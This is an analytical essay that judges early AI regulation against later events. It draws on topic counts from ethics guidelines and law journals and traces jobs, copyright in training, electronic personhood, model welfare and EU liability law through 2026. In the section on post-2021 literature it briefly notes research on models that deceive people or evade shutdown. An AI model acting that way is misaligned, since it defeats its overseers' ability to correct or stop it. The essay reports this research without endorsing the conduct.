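The White House deserves less credit than its high marks suggest. The sentences on self-improving software and on milestones take up very little of two long documents, and the council itself told policymakers not to give such fears much weight. Still, those sentences describe a mechanism.

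The Chinese mark for remedy needs a different kind of caution, because the State Council was describing what it meant to do and had the power to do it. In 2023 China began requiring security assessments of chatbots offered to the public. This shows that the government persisted with its own plan, which is not quite the same as foreseeing what would be needed.

None of the five clearly identified general-purpose models and their developers as what to regulate. No such product existed in 2016 or 2017, so a legislator would have had trouble explaining what rules for one applied to. The mistake in the European definition was more avoidable, because software that made important decisions without a physical body was already common, and the members had written about it in their own recitals.

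### What a committee hears and what it leaves out

A parliamentary inquiry is a good way to find out what people already worry about. Witnesses describe problems from their work, other committees send opinions, and members add what they hear from voters. Before the European vote, Delvaux took questions from the public on Facebook. Most concerned privacy, unemployment, robots' legal rights and possible misuse, according to L24's *Seminar on robotics*. The resolution covers all four subjects. The same process produced the passages on discrimination, explanation and emotional attachment, which match many of the state laws and incident reports of the 2020s but have no counterpart in SB 53.

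Unlikely dangers fare worse, and the fate of Delvaux's recital on human survival suggests why. The robotics industry had views on a robot tax, and its researchers and innovators had told members that liability rules might come too early. No comparable group would notice if a warning about the coming decades were dropped. Members can easily trade away a sentence that some of them find embarrassing, especially when it leads to no practical measure. Nevejans took the danger seriously and cited the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, but she also worried that the term "smart robot" would frighten the public and hold back the industry.

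Expert evidence also presents a problem. If nine out of ten witnesses think something is decades away, a committee will report that it is decades away. That is a reasonable summary of opinion but a poor basis for deciding what to do, since a one-in-ten chance of something very serious may justify some preparation. The European members never said how likely they thought AI was to surpass people, or what evidence would make them take the possibility more seriously. They replaced "a few decades" with "in the long-term", which is harder to prove wrong and gives legislators less to act on.

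The White House's answer, that near-term and long-term fears call for the same policies, is better than leaving the subject out. It is right about research funding and training more safety engineers, but not about measures that make sense only if models become dangerous in themselves, such as checking before release whether a model can help a beginner make a weapon. Asking companies to report their progress was an easy way to find out when such measures might be needed. But it was only a recommendation, and the administration that made it left office three months later. The US government first required American companies to report on the training of their most powerful models in 2023, when those models were already on sale.

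## What the early literature discussed, by count

Five official texts are a small sample, and one of them is remembered mainly for a single clause about electronic persons. By 2020 law journals had published thousands of articles that mentioned AI, and governments, companies and charities had issued dozens of lists of ethical principles. Several groups of researchers sorted this material by topic before ChatGPT's release, so they had no reason to look for its precursors. In their counts, the most common subjects were discrimination, privacy, transparency and accountability. This does not support the claim that the early debate was about jobs, intellectual property and robot personhood.

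### Seventy-three articles on regulating AI

Folberth and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling problems, harvesting benefits*, reviewed the academic debate on regulation itself. They searched for peer-reviewed journal articles from 2016 to 2020 and got 4,370 results. They read 147 of these in full and kept 73, about one result in sixty. One of the 73 appeared in 2016, eight in 2017, nine in 2018, 31 in 2019 and 24 in 2020, so three-quarters of the sample counts as late. However, journals publish slowly, and some of the 2019 articles were probably finished before OpenAI announced GPT-2 that February.

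The team coded the articles for the risks and harms they described and for the regulators, policy frameworks and instruments they proposed. The four leading concerns were discrimination, privacy, opacity (nobody can see how a system reached its result) and accountability (it is unclear who must answer for that result). The team ranked the concerns in words but gave no number for each, so the size of the gap between discrimination and, for example, physical safety is unknown.

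All four concerns can arise from a single decision. A bank, an employer or a court uses a program to judge a person. The program has learned from past decisions and may repeat old prejudices, and it needs a lot of personal data to work. The person cannot find out the reason for the decision, and the organisation can blame the program's supplier. The frontier laws of the 2020s address a different problem that arises in a different way. For these four concerns, the natural target of regulation is the organisation using the program rather than the developer of a general-purpose model.

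The remedies discussed in the 73 articles were closer to what lawmakers later adopted or considered. They included bans on particular uses, approval before a system may be sold or used, technical standards, and duties to disclose information. California's Senate Bill 53 relies mainly on disclosure, and approval resembles the power to block a model's release that Senate negotiators discussed in 2026. The articles also covered frameworks built on general principles and risk-based frameworks, in which duties grow with the danger of the use, as they later did in the EU's AI Act. Folberth and colleagues concluded that the debate was still immature and much of it unclear.

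The review left out articles on robotics, deepfakes, autonomous weapons and single sectors such as medicine, as well as all reports and books. Most authors who discussed electronic persons did so in writing about robotics, and deepfakes and weapons are two of the main forms of misuse. If neither personhood nor misuse seems prominent in the 73 articles, that is partly because of these exclusions. The review is good evidence that scholars who wrote about AI regulation in general worried most about unfair and unexplained decisions, but it can't show how many of them there were compared with scholars writing about robots.

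### Ethics guidelines and their missing subjects

Guidelines give a wider view, because governments and companies wrote them as well as academics. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI, 88 per cent released after 2016. The collection included the European Parliament committee's report on robots, the House of Lords report and brief public statements by companies. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47.

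Jobs came up mostly under solidarity, which Jobin and colleagues found in only six documents, although public bodies also raised the labour market when they wrote about justice. Intellectual property was not among the eleven principles or the terms grouped under them. Personhood came up in a few documents that discussed whether a machine could itself be held accountable. Jobin and colleagues cited one that favoured treating AI in a human-like manner and six that held that only people could be ultimately responsible.

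Some guidelines mentioned misuse, such as cyberwarfare and malicious hacking, as part of avoiding harm, but they usually addressed other harms, mainly discrimination, loss of privacy and bodily injury. To prevent these, they proposed tests, monitoring, and audits by independent third parties or governments, and a few proposed making whistleblowing easier. All of these measures now have counterparts in the frontier laws. The early guidelines contained many of the right tools, but intended them for problems like a biased scoring program rather than a model that might help someone build a weapon.

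Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, examined a smaller sample of 22 major guidelines and applied a stricter rule, counting an issue only if a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph, with an exception for very short documents. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 18 of the 22 and accountability in 17. Far fewer guidelines covered employment (nine) or a category combining dual use, military AI and the arms race (eight).

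Hagendorff suggested that the leading subjects were the ones for which engineers had, or could develop, technical fixes. A company can measure whether its program rejects more women than men and adjust it, and several firms already offered tools for this. The availability of fixes probably explains some of the pattern, especially in company guidelines, but civil rights groups cared about the same subjects because people were already complaining about them.

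He also noted that hardly any guideline discussed political abuse through automated propaganda, deepfakes or election fraud, and that almost none dealt with energy use, mining or the low-paid workers who label data. He added that researchers had published very few papers on the misuse of AI, although those few showed how much damage it could do.

At least two documents in Hagendorff's sample discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with the full range of human abilities, although he states that the guidelines do not. The White House report of October 2016 considered such machines and advised against basing policy on them, and OpenAI's charter of 2018 is almost entirely about them. Hagendorff regarded the subject as purely speculative, and his table has no row for it, so his count leaves these discussions out.

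Both studies count each document once, so Microsoft's 75-word list counts as much as the 108,092 words of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a guideline from an international engineering association. Four of Hagendorff's 22 documents are annual reports from one institute. Only one of the 22 is wholly about misuse, but it contains about a tenth of the sample's words. Many documents also appear in both studies, so their agreement on fairness and privacy is weaker evidence than it seems.

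### Law journals since 1960

Most guidelines date from after 2016, but there is an older literature. *Return of the AI* (Rosca, Covrig and colleagues, 2020) analysed 3,931 articles published between 1960 and 2018, drawn from a large database of law journals. It included any article that used the phrase "artificial intelligence" at least once.

There were too many articles to read closely, so the researchers used topic modelling, a statistical method that ignores word order and finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same articles. It treats each group as a topic and each article as a mixture of topics. The researchers settled on 35 topics, named them from their most heavily weighted words and sample titles, and counted the three largest topics in each article.

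The earliest articles were mainly about software for lawyers rather than robots. In the first period, 45 per cent had legal technology among their main topics and 21 per cent had information retrieval, which here meant finding cases and statutes by computer. These percentages are based on few articles, and the researchers warned against giving much weight to anything before about 1986.

Autonomous vehicles, military technology, privacy and algorithmic decision-making all received more attention with the rise of deep learning (the many-layered neural networks behind most recent progress in AI). Algorithmic decision-making is a broader category than fairness, since it includes articles on predicting the outcome of lawsuits. Even so, the simultaneous rise is evidence against a simple sequence in which robots came first and unfair algorithms later.

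The common account fits the law journals better than the guidelines in one respect, since patents and copyright each had a topic, and so did labour and company law. But the copyright topic contains many words such as "program", "copy" and "fair", which suggests that many of its articles were about copying software rather than works made by machines. The leading words of the personhood topic include "child" and "animal" but not "robot". None of the 35 topics corresponds to dangerous capabilities or the testing of models. With so few topics for so many articles, the method would have merged a small literature on those subjects into a larger topic, so their absence from the list shows only that any such literature was small.

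Legal scholars were also writing about robots before the excitement of the 2010s. In *Back to the Future*, a summary of work on the same articles, Goanta, van Dijck and Spanakis (2019) observed that robotics had advanced a good deal since the mid-1980s, but lawyers were still asking much the same questions about it. They doubted that many new combinations of question and answer remained, and suggested that some scholars chose fashionable subjects for reputation or funding. They also warned that, after a sharp rise in the number of articles between 2016 and 2018, scholars could struggle to keep track of them and repeat earlier research.

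English-language journals and guidelines dominate all these counts, but Chinese papers evidently discussed both robots and data protection too. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a study of Chinese academic papers, found 110 that referred to ethical guidelines. Of these, 43 cited the EU's data protection regulation and 37 cited the Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 short story by Isaac Asimov.

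### The same subjects after 2021

*Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (Hagendorff, 2024) reviewed 179 papers from 2021 onwards on systems that produce text or images. It sorted 378 separate issues into 19 groups and ranked the groups by how often they came up. The results are only loosely comparable with the earlier counts, because this review covered mostly academic papers and the earlier ones covered guidelines.

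| | Jobin and colleagues: documents out of 84 | Hagendorff, 2020: guidelines out of 22 | Hagendorff, 2024: rank out of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 68 | 18 | 1st |
| Safety | 60, as avoiding harm | 16, with cybersecurity | 2nd |
| Privacy | 47 | 18 | 5th |
| Transparency | 73 | 16 | 13th |
| Misuse | Not counted separately | 8, with military AI | 10th for cybercrime; also part of safety |
| Jobs | Mostly within solidarity (6) | 9 | 12th |
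| Testing and auditing | Not counted separately | 12, with human oversight | 14th |
| Intellectual property | No category | No category | 17th |
| Legal status of AI | No category | 10, with legislation in general | No category |

Fairness had been at or near the top of the earlier counts, and after ChatGPT it came first by a wide margin. Safety ranked high in both periods, but its meaning changed. In the guidelines it usually meant that a system should be secure and not injure anyone. In the later papers it covered superhuman systems, models that deceive people or evade shutdown, and help with biological weapons. This change is the clearest sign in any of the counts that dangerous capabilities were moving from the edge of the debate towards the centre. Jobs and copyright, which supposedly dominated the earlier debate, still ranked low in the later papers.

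Hagendorff did not think the new prominence of these dangers was justified. He followed the citations behind the claim that language models could help people make pathogens and found only a handful of experiments, which in his view did not show that a model was more useful than a search engine. He also thought the evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks was thin. He was right that repeating a claim often does not make it well supported. But the evidence on cyberattacks concerned the models of early 2024 and was a poor guide to later ones. By the autumn of 2026, several companies' models had broken into real systems during tests.

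### From robots to algorithmic decisions

The usual chronology, in which robots and liability came before algorithmic fairness, fits official attention better than the literature as a whole. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, the few lawyers who wrote about AI were mostly interested in legal software. Questions about robots were familiar by the late 1980s, and a parliament addressed them in the resolution of February 2017. By then, scholars and campaigners were already writing about biased algorithms.

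Official attention then moved quickly from robots to AI systems in general. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" whose requirements included privacy, transparency, non-discrimination and accountability. Guidelines from companies and governments had covered the same subjects, and most of the articles that Folberth and colleagues reviewed came out in 2019 or 2020. Robots were no longer the standard example of what a general law on AI was for, though they were still discussed and the number of articles on self-driving cars was still growing.

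Dangerous capability and misuse remained minority subjects throughout, though misuse was less neglected than the common account implies.

### The harms behind the fairness agenda

Fairness drew attention because of real cases. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Among defendants in one Florida county who were not charged with a new offence over the next two years, the program had rated about 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, against 23 per cent of white defendants. Its maker replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both findings could be true, and researchers soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both standards of fairness.

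COMPAS was in use before most of the guidelines existed, so they deserve credit for describing a harm but not for predicting it. Face recognition is a better example of anticipation. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial programs for classifying faces as male or female were wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but for at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. This task is simpler than identifying a suspect, but the results pointed to the same weakness. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a black man, for a theft he had not committed, after a face recognition program wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to an image from a shop's security camera.

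## What became of the proposals on jobs, copyright, personhood and liability

Jobs, copyright, robot personhood and liability took up less of the early literature than the common account suggests, but authors made forecasts about all four and proposed remedies. Many of those forecasts are now old enough to compare with events. A forecast counts as mistaken here if its deadline passed without the event or its reasoning proved false, and as premature if the event has begun but later than the author expected. An author could also choose the right topic but get the mechanism wrong, for instance by expecting disputes over who owns a machine's paintings when the lawsuits were about the paintings used to train it.

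### Sixty years of forecasts about jobs

In August 1964 the US Congress set up a commission to find out whether machines were putting Americans out of work. Unemployment had been persistent since the Korean War, and some people feared that machines would soon do nearly everything. The commissioners included the economist Robert Solow, the car workers' union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company made them.

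In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress rejected the fear that technology would cause mass unemployment. It blamed the unemployment of the previous decade on an economy that had grown too slowly. Output per hour had risen by 2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2 per cent a year since then, and the labour force was about to grow by 1.9 per cent a year. If working hours stayed the same, the economy would therefore have to grow by about 5 per cent a year to stop unemployment from rising. The commission thought that technology determined which people lost their jobs, but that the number who stayed out of work and the difficulty newcomers had in finding a first job depended on growth.

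The commission still proposed government jobs for people nobody else would hire, a guaranteed minimum family income, 14 years of free education and a national computer system for matching workers with vacancies. Unemployment had fallen from about 5 per cent when President Lyndon Johnson approved the commission to 3.8 per cent by the time it reported, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). The fear that led to the commission was therefore mistaken about the 1960s. Congress paid for public-service jobs in the 1970s but never enacted the income guarantee.

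In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), the AI researcher Nils Nilsson argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human labour. He thought people should welcome this, since most of them would rather do something other than their present job. He suggested that they feared it because most people depend on a job for their income, and many also depend on it for their sense of worth. On this view, the danger is that the economy produces plenty but people without work cannot buy any of it, so the remedy is to find another way to distribute income. Decades later, in *The Future of Work*, Nilsson still named employment as his main concern about AI.

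The robot tax, meant to pay for retraining, was a more modest idea. The European Parliament rejected it in February 2017, and Delvaux said the members who voted against it had disregarded citizens' concerns, New Atlas reported. The next day Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, endorsed such a tax. He said that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income, so "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level" (Morris, 2017, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*). Gates wanted the tax to slow automation at least temporarily and to pay for other kinds of work, according to Quartz's *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*.

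The main objection to a robot tax was that nobody could define a robot for tax purposes. In *Would Bill Gates's proposed robot tax help workers?*, the Tax Policy Center noted that washing machines put many launderers out of work but also helped millions of women take paid jobs. A tax office would have to separate machines that save labour from machines that make labour more productive, and the same machine may do both. Chatbots make this harder because a law firm that buys a subscription and then hires two assistants instead of four owns no machine that a tax inspector could count.

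### Employment in 2025 and 2026

The White House's December 2016 report cited estimates that automation threatened between 9 and 47 per cent of American jobs over a decade or two. The first of those decades is now over. The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, used payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job displacement. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

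The November 2025 version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), using data up to September 2025, estimated a relative decline of 16 per cent in young people's employment, and the gap has since widened. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, with little increase in departures. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace a task, while employment is flat or rising in those where they mostly use it as an aid. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for remote work and each job's sensitivity to interest rates.

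The researchers caution that the pattern weakens when they control for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They call their findings early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in a national household survey and did not find it. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August 2026, because graduates look for their first jobs in summer, when their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. The rate in summer 2026 was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.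 The official rate excludes people who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks. Including them raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

Both results could be right. If a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer becomes a shop manager instead, employment falls in an exposed occupation but unemployment does not rise. A household survey also includes fairly few recent graduates, so it could miss a moderate increase in their unemployment. The two studies suggest that AI may have closed some routes into skilled work, while most of the people affected have found something else to do. Losing those routes matters because people learn a profession in their first job, but it is far from the mass unemployment that people feared in 1964.

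The exposed occupations in the Stanford data include software engineering, which is well paid, as well as customer service. This also differs from what the White House expected in 2016, when it calculated that low-paid workers were much more exposed than professionals. Gates's tax would not have fitted the pattern either, because it depends on comparing a robot with the worker it replaced, and here employers mostly seem to have left jobs unfilled.

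The fall in the **labour share**, the part of a country's income that goes to workers, is weaker evidence than it first appears. It does not necessarily mean that pay is falling, because profits can grow faster than wages, as they have. The share fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. On a different measure, pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

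AI can't explain most of the decline in labour's share of US income. The share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a Federal Reserve speech summarised in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco argued that the productivity gains so far also predate AI. The decline still matters for Nilsson's argument. He meant his remedy for an economy in which fewer people could live from wages, and the case for it does not depend on which technology, if any, moved income from workers to owners.

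By 2026 jobs were also a campaign issue. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026), by a *Straits Times* correspondent, describes people in Pennsylvania angry about data centres, electricity costs and the threat to jobs. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that Democrats spent $4 million on advertisements days before the midterm elections to test the power of anxiety about AI in competitive House races.

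Estimates of how much this moved voters depend on the question asked. Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found only 1 per cent named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest figure for any option. In the exit polls that Hickok and Rotenberg cited, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The figures are compatible, since people can care about several issues and vote mainly on one. Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies among the industries that Democrats should crack down on. The side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, but those results are little evidence of voters' views on employment. Another speaker at the same event said that AI executives' own warnings about job losses had added to public anxiety.

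Deadlines matter because a wrong forecast can look like an early one for years. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. His prediction remains open until 2030, and the upper end of the White House's range until 2036. Nilsson's claim had no deadline, so it deserves less credit if it comes true. The general concern about jobs looks premature rather than wrong, since some of the expected harm seems to have begun among young workers. The expectation that poorly paid workers would bear nearly all of it looks mistaken so far.

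### Copyright in what machines make

Disputes over AI and copyright can concern a program's output or the material used to train it. Someone who uses a program to make a picture may want to know who owns it, and people may object when a company copies pictures they made to train the program.

Early texts on copyright are best known for their treatment of who owns the authorship of computer output. In 1974 Congress created the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), which reported in 1978. CONTU compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter and saw no reasonable basis for treating it as contributing to authorship. It therefore concluded that the author of a work made with a computer was the person who used it.

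British legislators allowed for works with no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation" of the work. The Act protects the work for 50 years from the year it was made. Introducing the bill, the minister Lord Young said the government believed it was the first copyright law anywhere to deal specifically with the advent of AI.

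The section has hardly ever mattered in court. In the best-known case, *Nova v. Mazooma* (2006), a judge had to decide who was the author of the successive images displayed by a computer pool game. He chose the programmer because the player had only played the game. The answer is less clear for a picture from a general-purpose model, because both the company that trained the model and the customer who described the picture made arrangements necessary for creating it. In December 2024 the British government proposed to remove the protection unless it received evidence that the section was useful.

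American law has stayed close to CONTU's answer. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture with his program as its sole author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the author must be human, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The US Copyright Office advised in January 2025 that a prompt alone does not give a user enough control over the result to be its author. People can still claim copyright in their own contribution, such as the way they arrange or alter generated images. Chinese judges have been more willing to protect generated images. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected a picture made with Stable Diffusion because the user had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings.

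These rules leave some businesses unsure what they own, but the disputes have involved little money. A company that makes a thousand advertisements a day with a model can manage without exclusive rights to each one.

### Copyright in what machines learn from

The largest copyright disputes concern training. Developers download and copy books, articles, songs or pictures, then use the copies to adjust a model's parameters. Copyright owners usually have the sole right to make copies, so American developers rely on fair use, an exception under which judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the work's market. In other countries, the result may depend on an exception for data mining or on where the training took place.

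| Case | Date | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (US) | February 2025; appeal, September 2026 | Summaries of legal cases, used for a rival search tool | Not fair use |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (US) | June 2025 | Books, some bought and some pirated | Training was fair use; keeping a pirated library was not |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (US) | June 2025 | Pirated books | Fair use, on the evidence the authors presented |
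| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (UK) | November 2025 | Photographs | The model was not itself an infringing copy; Getty had dropped its claim about training |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Germany) | November 2025 | Song lyrics | A model that had memorised lyrics infringed copyright |

The two California judges in the *Anthropic* and *Meta* cases disagreed about authors' argument that a model trained on novels could produce so many competing novels that the originals would sell less. William Alsup, in the Anthropic case, compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Vince Chhabria, in the Meta case, thought this was a poor comparison because a schoolchild can't flood a market. He expected that training without permission would often be illegal for this reason, but the authors suing Meta had offered hardly any evidence of such harm. Under his argument, whether it is lawful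 to copy books for training depends on what the model produces.

Anthropic settled the remaining claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the company could have faced about $72 billion. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Anthropic paid for how it got the books, and the settlement set no price for training on books acquired lawfully. The appeals court in the *Ross* case distinguished that company's search tool from generative AI, so its ruling also left open whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is lawful. The suits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still undecided in November.

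Some early authors considered the copyrighted works fed into computers as well as the output. Congress had asked CONTU about both, and the commission decided that putting a copyrighted work into a computer's memory was a form of copying. In 1978 it had databases in mind, not programs that learn to write from large collections of text. In 2014 Britain allowed researchers to copy works for non-commercial computer analysis if they could lawfully read them. The EU's copyright directive came late, in 2019, and permits data mining for any purpose unless the owner reserves the right. European courts now have to decide how far that exception covers the training of language models.

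Two American scholars came closer still. In *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2016), James Grimmelmann noticed that judges had gradually come to treat copying as harmless when only a machine would read the copies. In *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis* (2017), Benjamin Sobel argued that fair use might not protect programs that learn from expressive works to produce their own, because the programs could replace the people whose work they had copied. Chhabria accepted largely the same argument eight years later.

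The early official texts on AI and authorship correctly identified copyright as an issue but were mostly wrong about how it would arise. They assumed a program whose maker had written all its rules, and such a program needs few books by other people. Once developers relied on learning from data, other people's work became one of their main raw materials, and the important copyright question became whether they could use it for training.

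### From electronic persons to model welfare

The legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) whether an AI system could ever hold rights and duties. In one of his two imaginary cases, a program manages money in trust. At first it advises a human trustee, then the trustee does little except sign what it recommends, and finally someone writing a will names the program itself as trustee.

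Solum took two objections to the AI trustee seriously. The first was that a trustee who breaks the rules must compensate the beneficiaries, and a program owns nothing. He answered that the program could be insured, although punishment still would not work on it. The second was that a trustee sometimes has to use judgement in a situation that the person who set up the trust never imagined. Solum thought a program that could not do this should not be a trustee, at least without a human to take over in such cases.

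Solum's second case was an AI that claimed constitutional rights, including freedom from slavery. Opponents might reply that it lacked a soul, consciousness or feelings. Solum doubted that philosophy alone could settle the dispute. He thought there would be good reason to treat the AI as a person if it behaved like one in every part of life and scientists found that the processes behind its behaviour resembled those of a human mind. He presented this as a thought experiment and did not predict when the question might become practical.

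The electronic person that the European Parliament suggested in 2017 was a way to pay for damage, and was much closer to Solum's trustee than to his claimant. A victim would claim against the robot, and an insurer or a fund would pay. This was attractive because the victim would no longer have to work out whether the programmer, the owner or the user was at fault. Pinsent Masons' *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws* explains that members also did not want a victim's damages limited merely because a machine had done the harm.

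Compensating victims does not require making robots legal persons. A robot has only the money that people give it, so they might as well insure the damage directly. Personhood could also leave victims worse off, because a manufacturer that transferred its liability to a robot with a small fund could avoid paying the rest once the fund was empty. *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two lawyers, made this objection and warned that people would use artificial persons as a shield against liability.

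In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics published an open letter to the European Commission opposing legal personality for robots. They rejected three existing models for the new status. If robots were persons as humans are, they would have human rights, such as a right to dignity or to pay. If they were persons as companies are, there would have to be people behind them to represent and direct them. A trust would likewise need a human trustee in the last resort. The experts added that the proposal was based on an overestimate of what even the most advanced robots could do. Nevejans, who had already advised the Parliament's committee against the idea, signed the letter. The Parliament dropped the idea in October 2020, when it stated in a resolution on liability that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

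Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Their laws also exclude animals and features of the landscape, because legislators were reacting partly to campaigns for the rights of rivers and apes. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and preventing them from marrying or owning property. None of these measures affects whether a company has to pay for harm its system causes.

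Soon afterwards, a different debate began about whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally. Anthropic started a research programme on what it calls model welfare in April 2025, and that August it gave two of its models the ability to end abusive conversations. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, while saying it was highly uncertain whether they had any moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and that models trained to believe their welfare matters will become very hard to control.

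Neither side's position in this dispute depends on electronic personhood. An owner can have duties towards a dog although the dog is not a legal person, and a company has legal personality although nobody thinks it can suffer. Electronic personhood was a mistaken way to compensate victims, and critics explained why at the time. Solum's other question, about what an AI might be owed for its own sake, was probably premature. People designing real products now disagree about it, but there is still no accepted test for machine consciousness.

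### Liability after the two European directives

In 2017, the European members' main worry was that victims might be unable to prove who or what had caused the damage. The Commission proposed two directives that dealt with this on 28 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, so both count as late.

The **AI Liability Directive** would have applied to negligence claims, in which the victim has to prove that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Causation is especially hard to prove when nobody can see how a system reached its result. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If a defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent the harm, the court could in certain conditions have presumed that the breach caused the system's output, unless the defendant showed otherwise. The proposal could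 have helped someone rejected for a job by a biased program as well as someone with a physical injury. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October.

The revised **Product Liability Directive** became law. It replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. Member states must write the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. They impose strict liability, so a victim must prove that a defect caused damage but need not prove carelessness. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if it was developed outside a commercial activity.

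Suppose a company sells a medical chatbot that tells a patient to take a dangerous dose. The patient can sue the company, and may be able to sue the developer of the underlying model as the maker of a defective component. If the defendant disobeys an order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. When the court judges whether a product is defective, it considers the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold, which the members had seen as the source of the difficulty.

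The directive has important gaps. It covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss, so the rejected job applicant must rely on other law. A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. The defence may help developers of general-purpose models, whose abilities are sometimes discovered only after release.

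Of the four early concerns, the one about liability proved the most accurate. The members identified the problem and part of its mechanism, and they considered strict liability for the producer as one of the remedies. Their main mistake was to write only for machines with bodies, while the new law includes software. The directive does not include the register of robots, the compensation fund or the compulsory insurance. Legislators also did not adopt the American lawyer Matthew Scherer's 2016 proposal to lighten liability for AI systems that a public agency had certified.

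American judges have mostly applied existing law. In August 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving a car using its driver-assistance software, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. The early authors had expected accidents of this kind, and the victims were able to sue without the law recognizing the software as an electronic person.

Another Florida case was further from anything in the early proposals. A mother sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to one of them and killed himself. In May 2025 the judge allowed her product liability claims to go ahead. The European resolution covered emotional attachment to robots in one part and liability in another, but did not address the possibility that a victim might sue over the attachment itself. Character.AI and Google,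 also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court will not decide in this case whether a manufacturer is liable for what a chatbot says.

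## Legal scholars' designs for an AI regulator

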